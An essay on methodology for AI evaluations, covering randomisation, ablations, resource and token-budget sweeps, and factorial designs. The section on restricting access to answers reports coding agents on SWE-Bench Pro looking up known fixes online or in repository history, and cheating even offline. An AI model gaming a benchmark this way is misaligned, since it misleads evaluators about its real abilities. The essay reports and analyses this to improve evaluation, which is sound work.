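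Evaluators often get repeatable scores by fixing the prompt and running every trial in an identical packaged copy of the software (pinning the container). This repeatability helps them find other sources of variation, but it doesn't show what the scores would be with another prompt or another version of the software.

Wentworth acknowledges this problem. If the scientists always test sleds at roughly the same air pressure, they won't learn whether air pressure matters. Wentworth's main remedy is for someone to repeat the experiment elsewhere, where the accidental controls will hopefully be different. For example, Wentworth was once surprised by the pH of deionised water in Los Angeles. If a factor stays the same across all the replications, it probably stays the same wherever people use the result. The old results will generally work until someone wants to use a sled in space, which will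 require new experiments.

This remedy is weaker for software because two evaluators can download the same container and the same prompt file, whereas two chemistry laboratories inevitably have different water. The second evaluation then repeats the incidental features of the first. Users may not share those features, since every laboratory may run a benchmark with the same prompt while millions of users write their own. Wentworth's reasoning works better for something like the developer's servers, if evaluators and users both reach the model through them.

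An evaluator learns more from a replication if the second team builds its own prompt and harness from a written description. If the scores match, the differences between the two versions probably don't matter much, though two differences could cancel out. If the scores differ, as has happened between evaluation institutes, at least one factor is missing from the description.

The next step would resemble Wentworth's example of a biologist whose yeast cultures grow at different rates despite seemingly identical preparation. The biologist checks the position of the dishes, the order of preparation, mutations and many other factors, and finds that using starting cells of the same age removes most of the variation. Wentworth thinks this kind of search is worth more in the long run than testing one hypothesis at a time, because later experimenters can reuse the list of factors.

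### Can a short list cover wording?

Wentworth's most optimistic claim is that small sufficient sets usually exist, and the evidence is the success of science in general. Things interact directly only with what is near them, and a few numbers can often summarise distant influences. For example, a star's pull on another star depends mostly on the first star's total mass, not on how the plasma inside it moves.

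It is less clear that a prompt has a summary like mass. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as highly sensitive to phrasing and criticises standard benchmarks for typically reporting results from a single prompt. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) adds that the one number a typical evaluation reports is often the model's best case under carefully selected settings.

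A useful sufficient set needs features that many prompts share, such as length or answer format, and those features must predict the score. The exact text of a prompt is always sufficient in the sense that fixing it leaves no wording to vary. But a prompt with ten places where either of two words would do has 1,024 versions, and if the score depends on the exact text, the score on one version is little help in predicting the scores on the other 1,023.

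There is some evidence of patterns like this. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, studies how to measure very rare failures, for uses where 99.9% accuracy isn't good enough. They found that models fail systematically, not at random, on some school maths problems with interchangeable numbers. By concentrating on the versions most likely to cause failures, they could measure the failure rate with up to 156 times fewer model runs than with uniform sampling. This is encouraging for the search for features that matter, but they tested small or older models on narrow problems, where it is much easier to say what varies than in an agent's instructions.

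A set of factors that is sufficient at the settings an evaluator tested may not be sufficient at others. For example, an evaluator who tested only machines with plenty of memory could conclude that the size of the packages a model installs doesn't matter, when it does matter on machines with little memory.

Wentworth also suggests dealing with noise by predicting a distribution instead of each result. The average of several thousand die rolls is very predictable, even though no single roll is. An evaluator could similarly aim for a stable average over many wordings without explaining the score for each one. Medicine often does without a complete explanation too. In a review beneath Wentworth's essay, a reader objects that most medical research tests whether one treatment helps with one condition, even though the condition depends on many biological and environmental factors.

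### Why randomisation doesn't need balance

Clinical trials manage this by assigning treatments at random. In an evaluation, the evaluator would use a random number generator to choose which model runs in each time slot or on each server. A slow server could still run model A more often than model B, but only by chance.

Senn (2012), in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, quotes the philosopher John Worrall's objection that the chance of at least one factor being unbalanced between the two groups could be high, because there are indefinitely many factors, even if the chance for each is small. Worrall is right about that. With 1,000 independent factors and a 5% chance of a noticeable imbalance in each, about 50 will be unbalanced, and the chance that none will be is practically zero.

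Stephen Senn, a statistician who has worked mainly on drug trials, accepts that the groups will almost certainly be unbalanced. Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, argues that a valid analysis doesn't require balance, because it already allows for imbalance. Unlisted factors make runs of the same model differ from each other, and the evaluator can measure that spread. If runs of each model have a standard deviation of *s*, and each model has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is

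*s*√(2/*n*)

With a standard deviation of 5 points and 50 runs per model, the standard error of the difference between two models' mean scores is 1 point. This is true whether the 5 points come from one cause or ten thousand, because only the causes' combined effect can change the result.

The usual calculation would be wrong if the factors were balanced. Senn (2013), in *Indefinite irrelevance*, shows this with a trial in which each patient received both treatments. Differences between patients couldn't affect the comparison, so an analysis that counted them in the margin of error made it too wide. Most AI evaluations are like this trial, since every model attempts the same tasks. Suppose model A solves 60% of 500 tasks and model B solves 52%, with 46% solved by both. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.1 points for A's lead, while comparing the models task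 by task gives 2.0.

Senn uses two dice to explain when an evaluator can ignore a factor. The red die stands for a factor that affects the outcome, and the black die stands for the treatment. The chance that the dice add up to 10 is 1 in 12. If the red die has already been rolled but nobody has seen it, the chance is still 1 in 12. Once the red die is visible, the chance becomes 0 if it shows 3 or less and 1 in 6 if it shows 4 or more. A server that nobody recorded is like the hidden die. If the logs show which server each run used, and most of A's runs were on the slow one, the evaluator should adjust for the server even though the runs were randomised.

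The random assignment also has to choose among many possible arrangements. In *Fisher's Game with the Devil*, Senn (1994) imagines an asthma trial with eight doses, in which a hostile doctor makes up the readings. If a coin toss chooses between only two orders of drug and placebo, the doctor can report high readings for one set of doses and low readings for the other, making the drug look either extremely effective or extremely harmful, with equal probability. If the experimenter chooses at random among all 70 orders of four drug and four placebo doses, and judges the result against those 70, the doctor has only a 1 in 70 chance of making the drug look perfect.

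If an evaluator tosses one coin to decide which model runs on Monday and which on Tuesday, a server failure on one of those days affects only one model. Assigning each trial separately would spread the failure over both. The number of separate assignments also limits how strong the evidence can be. Ten patients can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so Senn (2026), in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, considers a two-sided p-value below about 0.8% suspect in a trial that small. The same limit would apply to an evaluation with five full runs of each of two models.

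### What random assignment leaves out

| Unlisted factor | Example | Does randomly assigning models to runs cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between runs, whichever model is running | Server load, time of day | Yes, as part of the standard error |
| Always goes with one model | A's requests always reach the server before B's | No, it stays mixed up with the model |
| The same in every run | Harness version, a fixed prompt | No, since no run shows what another setting would do |

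The second row has a close parallel in medicine. Some trials hide which treatment patients are getting by having them take one real drug and one dummy at about the same time. Senn points out that these trials usually don't randomise which one patients take first, so the results depend on the assumption that the order doesn't matter or is effectively random.

The third row is the more serious gap for AI evaluation. Senn distinguishes a treatment's average effect in a trial from its effect when doctors use it in general practice. Randomisation helps estimate the first, but estimating the second needs strong assumptions that are "plausibly false", partly because trial patients aren't a representative sample. Senn's 2026 defence of randomisation also assumes that the treatment doesn't interact with patients' characteristics. This makes the statistics easier to explain, but the equivalent interactions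 in AI evaluation, between model and setting, are the main problem in comparing models. A randomised evaluation can still estimate one model's average lead over another under the evaluation's own conditions, such as a single harness.

The evaluator can partly solve this by randomising the factor too. But choosing a prompt at random requires a defined population to choose from. Lior and colleagues use rewordings that keep the original prompt's meaning, and they estimate how many of these an evaluator has to sample to get a meaningful result. As a rough illustration, if scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across rewordings, the average over *k* of them has a standard error of 6/√*k*, so reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 36 rewordings.

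That average applies to prompts like the ones in the sample. Real users leave out details, paste in examples and make typing mistakes, any of which can change the meaning. If one model performs better with incomplete instructions, averaging over careful paraphrases won't reveal it, however many the evaluator uses.

### Requiring the right answer every time

An evaluator who varies the prompt also has to decide how to combine the results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers released that November, shows how much this choice matters. It has 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that keep the same logic but change the wording, objects or layout.

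The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. With four tries, they could solve 100% of the four-prompt families. But when a family counted only if the model got all four prompts right four times each, their average fell to 85.8%. The 85.8% is the most relevant figure for an automated system that nobody checks, while the 100% is more relevant for a user who can recognise a wrong answer and try again.

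Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶) would be free of errors, so the errors must cluster in a few families. On average, a family with any errors has between four and five. That is roughly what would happen if one variant failed on all four tries, though other patterns would fit too. This suggests that only rerunning the same prompts would miss part of the problem.

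The 85.8% combines inconsistency between repeats of one prompt with inconsistency between variants. An evaluator deciding what to control would want to know each separately, because more repeats help with inconsistency between repeats, while inconsistency between variants calls for a wider range of prompts. Kelly and colleagues define a measure for repeats of a single prompt as well as for whole families, and comparing the two would help to separate them.

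The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so models probably fail more often on the benchmark than on easy questions in general. Four of those five models came from Google and Anthropic, so the selection may also have made the test slightly harder for those companies' newer models than for OpenAI's. Faisal gives the human average on a single attempt as 90.8%, which is lower than Astra's.

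Kelly and colleagues restricted the benchmark to single replies so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness. Removing a factor is an effective control, but it means the benchmark doesn't measure how consistent the same model would be as an agent.

### How strong an unlisted factor would have to be

Evaluators can't sample every factor they fail to control, but they can do a simple version of the sensitivity analysis that Frauen and colleagues recommend with one formula. Suppose a factor is either present or absent in each run. Let *L* be model A's observed lead, *g* the number of points the factor adds to either model's score, and *d* the share of A's runs that have it minus the share of B's runs that do. Then

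corrected lead = *L* − *g* × *d*

Suppose A leads by 8 points on a public leaderboard, and the evaluator suspects that some teams tuned their prompts without reporting it. If 70% of A's entries and 30% of B's had this tuning, *d* is 0.4, and the tuning would have to add 20 points to erase the lead. If all of A's entries had it and none of B's did, 8 points would be enough. Anthropic found a 6-point gap between its tightest and loosest computing limits. An effect that large with a *d* of 0.4 would account for only 2.4 points of the lead.

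An effect too small to erase the lead can still make it uncertain. If the standard error is 2 points, a lead below about 4 points is hard to distinguish from noise, so tuning worth 10 points would be enough to do this. Factors can also add up, and four that each account for 2.4 points would reverse the lead. The comparison with known factors is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured the factors that have never varied.

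Randomisation makes *d* small. With 50 runs per model and a factor present in half of all runs, the two models' shares typically differ by about 0.1 by chance. The factor would then have to change the score by 80 points to erase an 8-point lead. Even if the shares differed by 0.2, it would have to change the score by 40 points.

The same formula works for a factor that was the same in every run, but *g* is now how much A's lead would shrink if the factor changed to its other setting, and *d* is the share of users with that setting. In the earlier example with two harnesses, *L* was 8 with harness 1 and *g* was 16, so A's lead disappears if half of users have harness 2.

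Randomly assigning models to runs can't reduce this *d*, because it depends on the users. The evaluator would have to find out which settings people use. Running both models at one other setting would then give a first estimate of *g*.

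## Experiments that change one factor at a time

The formula for unlisted factors needs a value for *g*, the number of points a factor is worth. The most direct way to get one is to change that factor, keep every other setting the same and run the evaluation again. The evaluator might remove a component (an ablation), add one to a bare setup, or raise a quantity such as memory through several levels (a sweep).

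Changing one factor at a time measures its effect at the settings the other factors had during the experiment. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a search tool that helps only when a second component summarises its output. Removing the tool from the full system measures what it adds when the summariser is present, but does not show whether it would help without one.

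Changing only one factor can be hard. Jarmak points out that deleting an agent's written instructions for a skill also shortens its prompt, and that replacing several agents with one can reduce the number of model calls. Removing a tool may also change nothing if the agent never uses it. In one of Jarmak's benchmarks, an agent worked on a task for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Its runs with and without the tool were effectively the same, so Jarmak excluded the task from the comparison. Jarmak recommends basing such exclusions on recorded tool use and, as with crashed runs, writing the rule beforehand. The result then applies only to tasks where agents use the tool, and the average effect over all tasks will be closer to zero.

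### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic began studying computing resources because its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to whether the model could solve the task.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The software that runs each task's container has separate settings for the resources it guarantees and the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard used a different provider, which let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

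Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1x) to no limit.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points but the success rate barely moved. Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The rest must have come from agents doing things they couldn't do before, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.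 Up to about 3x, extra resources mainly made the test more reliable, and beyond that they made it easier. An experiment with only the two extreme settings would have found the 6-point rise in success but not this change in what the extra resources did.

Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit separately, far enough apart to absorb brief spikes but close enough that scores at the two settings agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this gave a limit of 3x. Buchanan and colleagues note that Anthropic used a 1x guarantee and a 3x limit when it reported results for Claude Opus 4.6.

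This rule is sensible, but noisier evaluations pass it more easily. If the p-value of 0.40 refers to a 2-point rise between 1x and 3x, the standard error was about 2.4 points, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +7 points. An evaluator could instead choose a margin in advance, such as 1 point, and require the whole confidence interval to fit inside it. A margin that tight would take more than 20 times as many runs, so few evaluators will want it.

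Buchanan and colleagues used a rule that requires no agent runs when they repaired Terminal-Bench. They raised resource limits that were too tight until the reference solution had about 1.5 times what it needed. But an agent may reasonably choose an approach that needs more memory than the reference solution.

Anthropic also varied memory on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, using 227 problems with 10 samples each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at 5x than at 1x. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources. If each setting had 2,270 runs, the standard error of that difference is at most 1.5 points, and probably much less because agents solve many problems almost always or almost never. I consider the effect likely but not certain.

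Repeating the main experiment on other Anthropic models gave effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Anthropic hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. These results therefore don't justify subtracting 6 points from another model's score to correct for running without a memory limit.

### How large an effect has to be

An ablation has to change the result by more than the noise floor. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each with two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

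The gap between the best and worst of ten full runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points with a median of 1.5, is more useful for planning an ablation.

At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20. A 3-point drop in a single run after removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component mattered.

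Running each setting several times reduces the noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

*n* = 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)²

runs per setting, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5, that is 9 runs per setting for a 2-point effect and 36 for a 1-point effect. Smaller benchmarks need more runs. If the tasks were similarly unpredictable, a single run of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so comparing one run per setting could easily have missed Anthropic's 6-point effect.

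Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model pick the most likely token every time, didn't remove the noise. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, which can grow. In one example, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

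Noise can also be larger between days than within one. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored planning agents from 0 to 1, averaged four runs per setting, and treated differences below 0.035 as noise. But the same configuration's score could differ by up to 0.05 between nights, even with the same model-serving software, so they made nearly all their comparisons within one night. An evaluator who reuses last month's baseline for this month's ablation would miss this drift. Alternating between baseline and ablation runs is safer.

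The runs collected by Bjarnason and colleagues also include a test that changes only temperature. In the simpler of the two harnesses, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0, a difference far above the noise floor. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. Because Devstral-2's temperature changed much less, these results don't show which model is more sensitive to temperature.

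### Token budgets

An evaluator can test a range of token budgets without running each one separately, by giving every attempt a large budget and recording how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is then the share of attempts that had succeeded within that budget. Suppose four of five attempts succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 30 million tokens. The score is 20% at a budget of 2 million, 40% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million.

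Because all the scores come from the same attempts, luck in one run can't make a larger budget look worse than a smaller one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes claims about budgets as most credible when evaluators compare budgets this way. The method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same with a smaller budget. An agent that knew it had only 2 million tokens might have skipped some checks and finished within that limit, in which case the curve understates its score at small budgets.

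AISI used this approach on hacking tasks, first in work with Irregular, a company with its own private cyber tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the score by roughly the same number of points. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

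*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show the most they can do.

Newer models gained more from larger token budgets on these tasks. For one recent model, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Among models released over the past year, the estimated trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The evaluator's choice of budget therefore affects both how capable each model looks and how fast AI appears to be improving.

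The pattern is less clear on five other benchmarks, where McFadyen and colleagues tested six models and compared each benchmark's typical budget with a larger one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
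| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software bugs | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones mostly kept improving, though this result comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical budget. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. So newer models do usually seem to make better use of a large budget on long technical tasks, but an evaluator shouldn't assume this will hold on a new benchmark.

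The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their typical budgets were already large and were less than doubled. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. Someone who tested only budgets of 16 million tokens or more could wrongly conclude that the budget doesn't matter for fixing software bugs.

Besides varying the budget in these sweeps, McFadyen and colleagues added a feature that summarises old parts of an agent's history when it gets too long, and let agents submit answers repeatedly. Both features were present at every budget, so the comparison between budgets is fair within that setup. But someone comparing these scores with an older evaluation that lacked those features can't attribute the whole difference to the token budget. AISI acknowledges that it can't precisely separate the harness's contribution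 from the model's.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for some purposes. It explains that with a larger budget, models solve so many of its tasks that it can no longer estimate the longest task they can handle. The limit understates what models can do, but it lets AISI make estimates and compare them. I think using it is defensible for comparing models at one budget, but less so for measuring the pace of progress, because it understates newer models' abilities more.

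### Restricting access to the answers

SWE-Bench Pro uses bugs in public software that developers have already fixed, so an agent may be able to find the fix instead of working it out. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a 2026 test of this by Cursor. Cursor sells a coding agent and included its own model, Composer 2.5, in the comparison.

Cursor ran the benchmark in a standard harness and a strict one. The strict harness removes the software's recorded history before the agent starts and blocks internet access except to approved sources of software packages.

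| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

Drops this large are well above the noise, so access mattered for both models. The older Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by less than 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Cursor removed both kinds of access at once, so it is harder to tell which one mattered. An AI auditor that read 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts found that the model had looked up the fix on the web in 57% of them and in the software's history in 9%. This suggests that the web mattered more, but how often a model looks something up doesn't show how much its score depends on it. The auditor judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes had retrieved the fix. If the model had needed the fix every time, the strict harness would have lowered its score by 63% of 87.1, or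 about 55 points. The score fell by 14 points, so this estimate from the logs would have been about four times too high. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it had retrieved without looking them up, unless the strict harness still let some answers through or the auditor counted too many cases.

Blocking the internet also removes legitimate help such as documentation, which may account for some of the drop. Applying each restriction separately, and allowing documentation in one version, would help separate these causes.

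Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, although its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain also prefers benchmarks built from private software, like Cursor's CursorBench, so doubts about public benchmarks could benefit the company. Other researchers could check the result fairly easily, since the strict harness needs only two changes.

Access affected the ranking as well as the scores. When Cursor compared 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, all 18 scored lower in the strict harness, by 0.3 to 9.1 points. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, going from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort to 4.5 points behind it.

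The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Jain reports that agents tried to find the fix more often when they were prompted to keep working without stopping. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites other work in which agents still cheated without network access, but cheated less when the prompt listed the forbidden sources. The drops apply to older copies of these benchmarks. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history that contained the fixes, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a version of SWE-Bench Pro that is harder to game.

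### Adding components and removing them can give different answers

The result of a one-factor experiment can depend on the starting configuration. Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a search tool and a larger token budget help an agent, and the true scores are these.

| | Normal budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 40 | 40 |
| Search tool | 40 | 60 |

The tool might return so much text that an agent on the normal budget runs out of tokens before using any of it. Without the tool, the agent may have no good use for extra tokens.

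An evaluator who starts with the bare agent and adds each of the two components by itself will credit each with 0 points, and may abandon both even though they add 20 points together. An evaluator who starts with the full agent and removes each component by itself will credit each with 20 points. Those credits add up to 40, although the full agent is only 20 points better than the bare one. Both evaluators measured correctly, but neither result gives a component's value in general.

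The two answers for the tool differ by the interaction contrast:

(60 − 40) − (40 − 40) = 20

If it were zero, adding and removing would give the same answer.

Removing components one at a time can also understate their value. If either of two components alone raised the score from 40 to 60 and having both still gave 60, adding them singly would credit each with 20 points, while removing them singly would credit each with 0. This could happen with two search tools that find the same documents. An evaluator who saw that neither removal lowered the score might delete both and lose 20 points.

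Tian and colleagues found a real case like the first table. Their agent could have a ledger, which tracks its progress, and a file of lessons from earlier runs. With the ledger alone, the larger of their two main models scored within noise of its score with neither component. With both, it scored 0.076 higher than with neither on the tasks used for development and 0.092 higher on new tasks. Removing the lessons from the full harness lowered the score on new tasks by 0.076, and removing the ledger lowered it by 0.145. Those losses add up to 0.221, more than twice the 0.092 gained by adding both. The comparison is imperfect because removing the ledger also required removing some of the full harness's other components.

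The starting point includes settings that an evaluator may not think of as part of the comparison. Buchanan and colleagues compared two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2, using the same OpenAI models. With GPT 5.4, Codex led by about 20 points at the default time limit, but most of that gap disappeared when the agents had up to 32 times as long. With the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 was mostly slower rather than less capable. An evaluator who changed only the harness could therefore report a large or small effect, depending on the time limit.

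One check for interactions is to add each component to the bare agent and, separately, remove it from the full agent. For ten components, this takes 22 setups (the bare agent, the full agent, ten additions and ten removals), whereas testing every combination takes 1,024. If a component's effect differs between the two tests by more than the noise, it interacts with at least one other component. The check can miss interactions that cancel out, and it doesn't identify which components interact with each other. Identifying them takes a crossed experiment. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one on four additions to a coding agent.

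### When changing one factor is enough

Suppose a company's agent already has the search tool and the larger budget, and the company wants to know whether it can drop the tool. The company only needs to compare the scores of 60 and 40. The scores at the normal budget matter only if the company might change the budget too. Changing one factor is the right design for any question about a single change to a setup that will otherwise stay the same.

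Changing one factor at a time also works well for choosing what level to hold a factor at, as Anthropic did with memory. The evaluator should repeat the sweep after a major change to the models or tasks, because a limit that left one set of agents plenty of room may constrain the next.

One-factor experiments are also useful for finding out why a score looks wrong. Jarmak thinks a sequence of one-factor comparisons is usually enough to find the first claim that the evidence doesn't support. If a developer credits a high score to a model's skill at fixing bugs, and blocking access to the fixes lowers the score by 14 points, the developer needs to revise that claim regardless of how other factors affect the score.

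One-factor tests are also a reasonable first pass through a long list of factors, as long as evaluators don't assume they can ignore the factors that showed no effect. Testing 20 two-setting factors this way takes 21 setups, or 189 benchmark runs at 9 runs per setup, while testing every combination would take more than a million setups. At a 5% significance level, about one of the 20 factors would appear to matter by chance even if none did, so evaluators should retest any that appear to matter.

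An evaluator comparing models should make the change with every model. Cursor and AISI did this and found that the models responded very differently. If Cursor had tested only Opus 4.6, it would have concluded that access to the answers hardly mattered.

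## Experiments that cross several factors

To find out which factors interact, an evaluator has to change them in combination. Some statistical designs test only a small share of the combinations, but the ones that test the fewest are reliable only if interactions are negligible.

### Cells, main effects and interactions

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen settings, and each combination is called a cell. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a small factorial experiment on an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The experiment switches three of the agent's tools on and off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The tools are a specialised translation model, feedback from the Lean compiler, and search.

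The earlier example of a search tool and a token budget has four cells. The agent scored 60 with both the tool and the larger budget, and 40 in the other three cells. The main effect of the tool is the average score with it minus the average score without it:

(40 + 60)/2 − (40 + 40)/2 = 10

*Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a chapter on experimental design, uses the term "conditional main effect" for the tool's effect at one budget. Here the conditional effects are 0 and 20, so no agent in the table gains 10 points from the tool. Their difference, 20, is the interaction contrast. Textbooks usually halve it and call the result the interaction effect, which puts it on the same scale as a main effect.

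Factorial designs use every run to estimate every main effect. Suppose an evaluator tests three factors, each with two settings, and does one run for each of the eight combinations. The evaluator estimates each factor's main effect by comparing the four runs at one setting with the four at the other, so all eight runs contribute to all three estimates. An evaluator who changes one factor at a time from a default has only four setups, but needs four runs of each, 16 in total, to estimate the effects as precisely.

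An interaction takes more runs to measure than a difference between two setups. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. At that level of noise, detecting a 2-point difference between two setups takes 9 runs of each, or 18 in total. Detecting a 2-point interaction contrast takes 18 runs in each of four cells, or 72 in total, because the contrast combines the noise of four averages instead of two.

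Repeated runs also show how much of an apparent interaction is noise. If each cell has only one score, evaluators can't tell from the scores alone whether the variation that the main effects don't explain comes from an interaction or from noise.

### Running a fraction of the combinations

A fractional factorial design leaves out some cells. The smallest common example tests three factors in four runs instead of eight. Suppose the model from the earlier formatting example scores 70% when the harness and the prompt use the same format for tool calls, and 30% when they don't. The evaluator also wants to test memory, which in fact has no effect on this benchmark.

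| Run | Memory (A) | Harness format (B) | Prompt format (C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | JSON | JSON | 70% |
| 2 | High | XML | XML | 70% |
| 3 | Low | JSON | XML | 30% |
| 4 | Low | XML | JSON | 30% |

The design is balanced, with each setting appearing twice and each pair of factors appearing in all four combinations. But the high-memory runs average 70% and the low-memory runs average 30%, so the evaluator would conclude, wrongly in each case, that memory is worth 40 points and that neither format matters.

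Memory is high in exactly the runs where the formats match, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of memory from the interaction between the formats. What it estimates is

A + BC = 0 + 40 = 40

Statisticians say that A is aliased, or confounded, with BC, B with AC, and C with AB. ("Confounded" here does not refer to a common cause.) NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* explains that reading the result as a main effect assumes "sparsity of effects", meaning that the interaction is small compared with the main effect.

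The evaluator can undo the aliasing by running the other four combinations, where memory is high only when the formats differ. These runs give an estimate of −40 for A − BC. ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* shows that adding the two estimates leaves only the main effect. Half their sum is 0, the true effect of memory, and half their difference is 40, the interaction. But this requires all eight combinations, so it no longer saves any runs.

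Running a larger fraction of the combinations mixes fewer effects together. With five factors, an evaluator can run 16 of the 32 combinations, choosing those in which an odd number of factors are at their high setting. *Fractional factorial designs*, a chapter of online course notes, lists this design's aliases, which are effects that share an estimate. Each main effect is aliased with a four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction with a three-factor interaction. If interactions of three or more factors are negligible, the 16 runs give separate estimates of all five main effects and all ten two-factor interactions. Those 15 estimates and the overall average use up all 16 runs, so the evaluator still needs repeats to measure noise.

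Halving the design again mixes the main effects with two-factor interactions. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a floor-wax experiment that tests five factors in only 8 runs, where each main effect shares its estimate with one or two of these interactions.

Statisticians grade these designs by resolution, and JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs* defines the three most common grades.

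| Resolution | Example | Main effects share an estimate with | Pairs share an estimate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | 3 factors in 4 runs | Pairs | Main effects |
| IV | 4 factors in 8 runs | Interactions of three | Other pairs |
| V | 5 factors in 16 runs | Interactions of four | Interactions of three |

Ho and colleagues used a resolution IV design to test four additions to a coding agent, labelled R, S, X and M, in 8 of the 16 possible combinations. If R and S helped only when used together, the design would detect the effect but couldn't attribute it to that pair, because the R–S and X–M interactions share one estimate. They also ran the combination that the main effects predicted would be best, which was not among the original eight. This is a sensible check that requires only one more combination, and a large gap between the predicted and actual scores would suggest interactions.

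### Checking a half fraction against all 32 combinations

*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes using the 16-run design to test five additions to a coding harness, including subagents and a to-do list. It assumes that interactions among three or more additions are negligible, citing a study of configurable software in which interactions between pairs were the most common kind. That study is weak support for the assumption, because larger interactions can matter even if they are rarer.

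Another experiment allows a rough test of the assumption. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with all 32 combinations of five agent components (P, T, M, SR and R), each tested on 100 questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, T alone had the highest score, 0.284, while all five components together scored 0.210.

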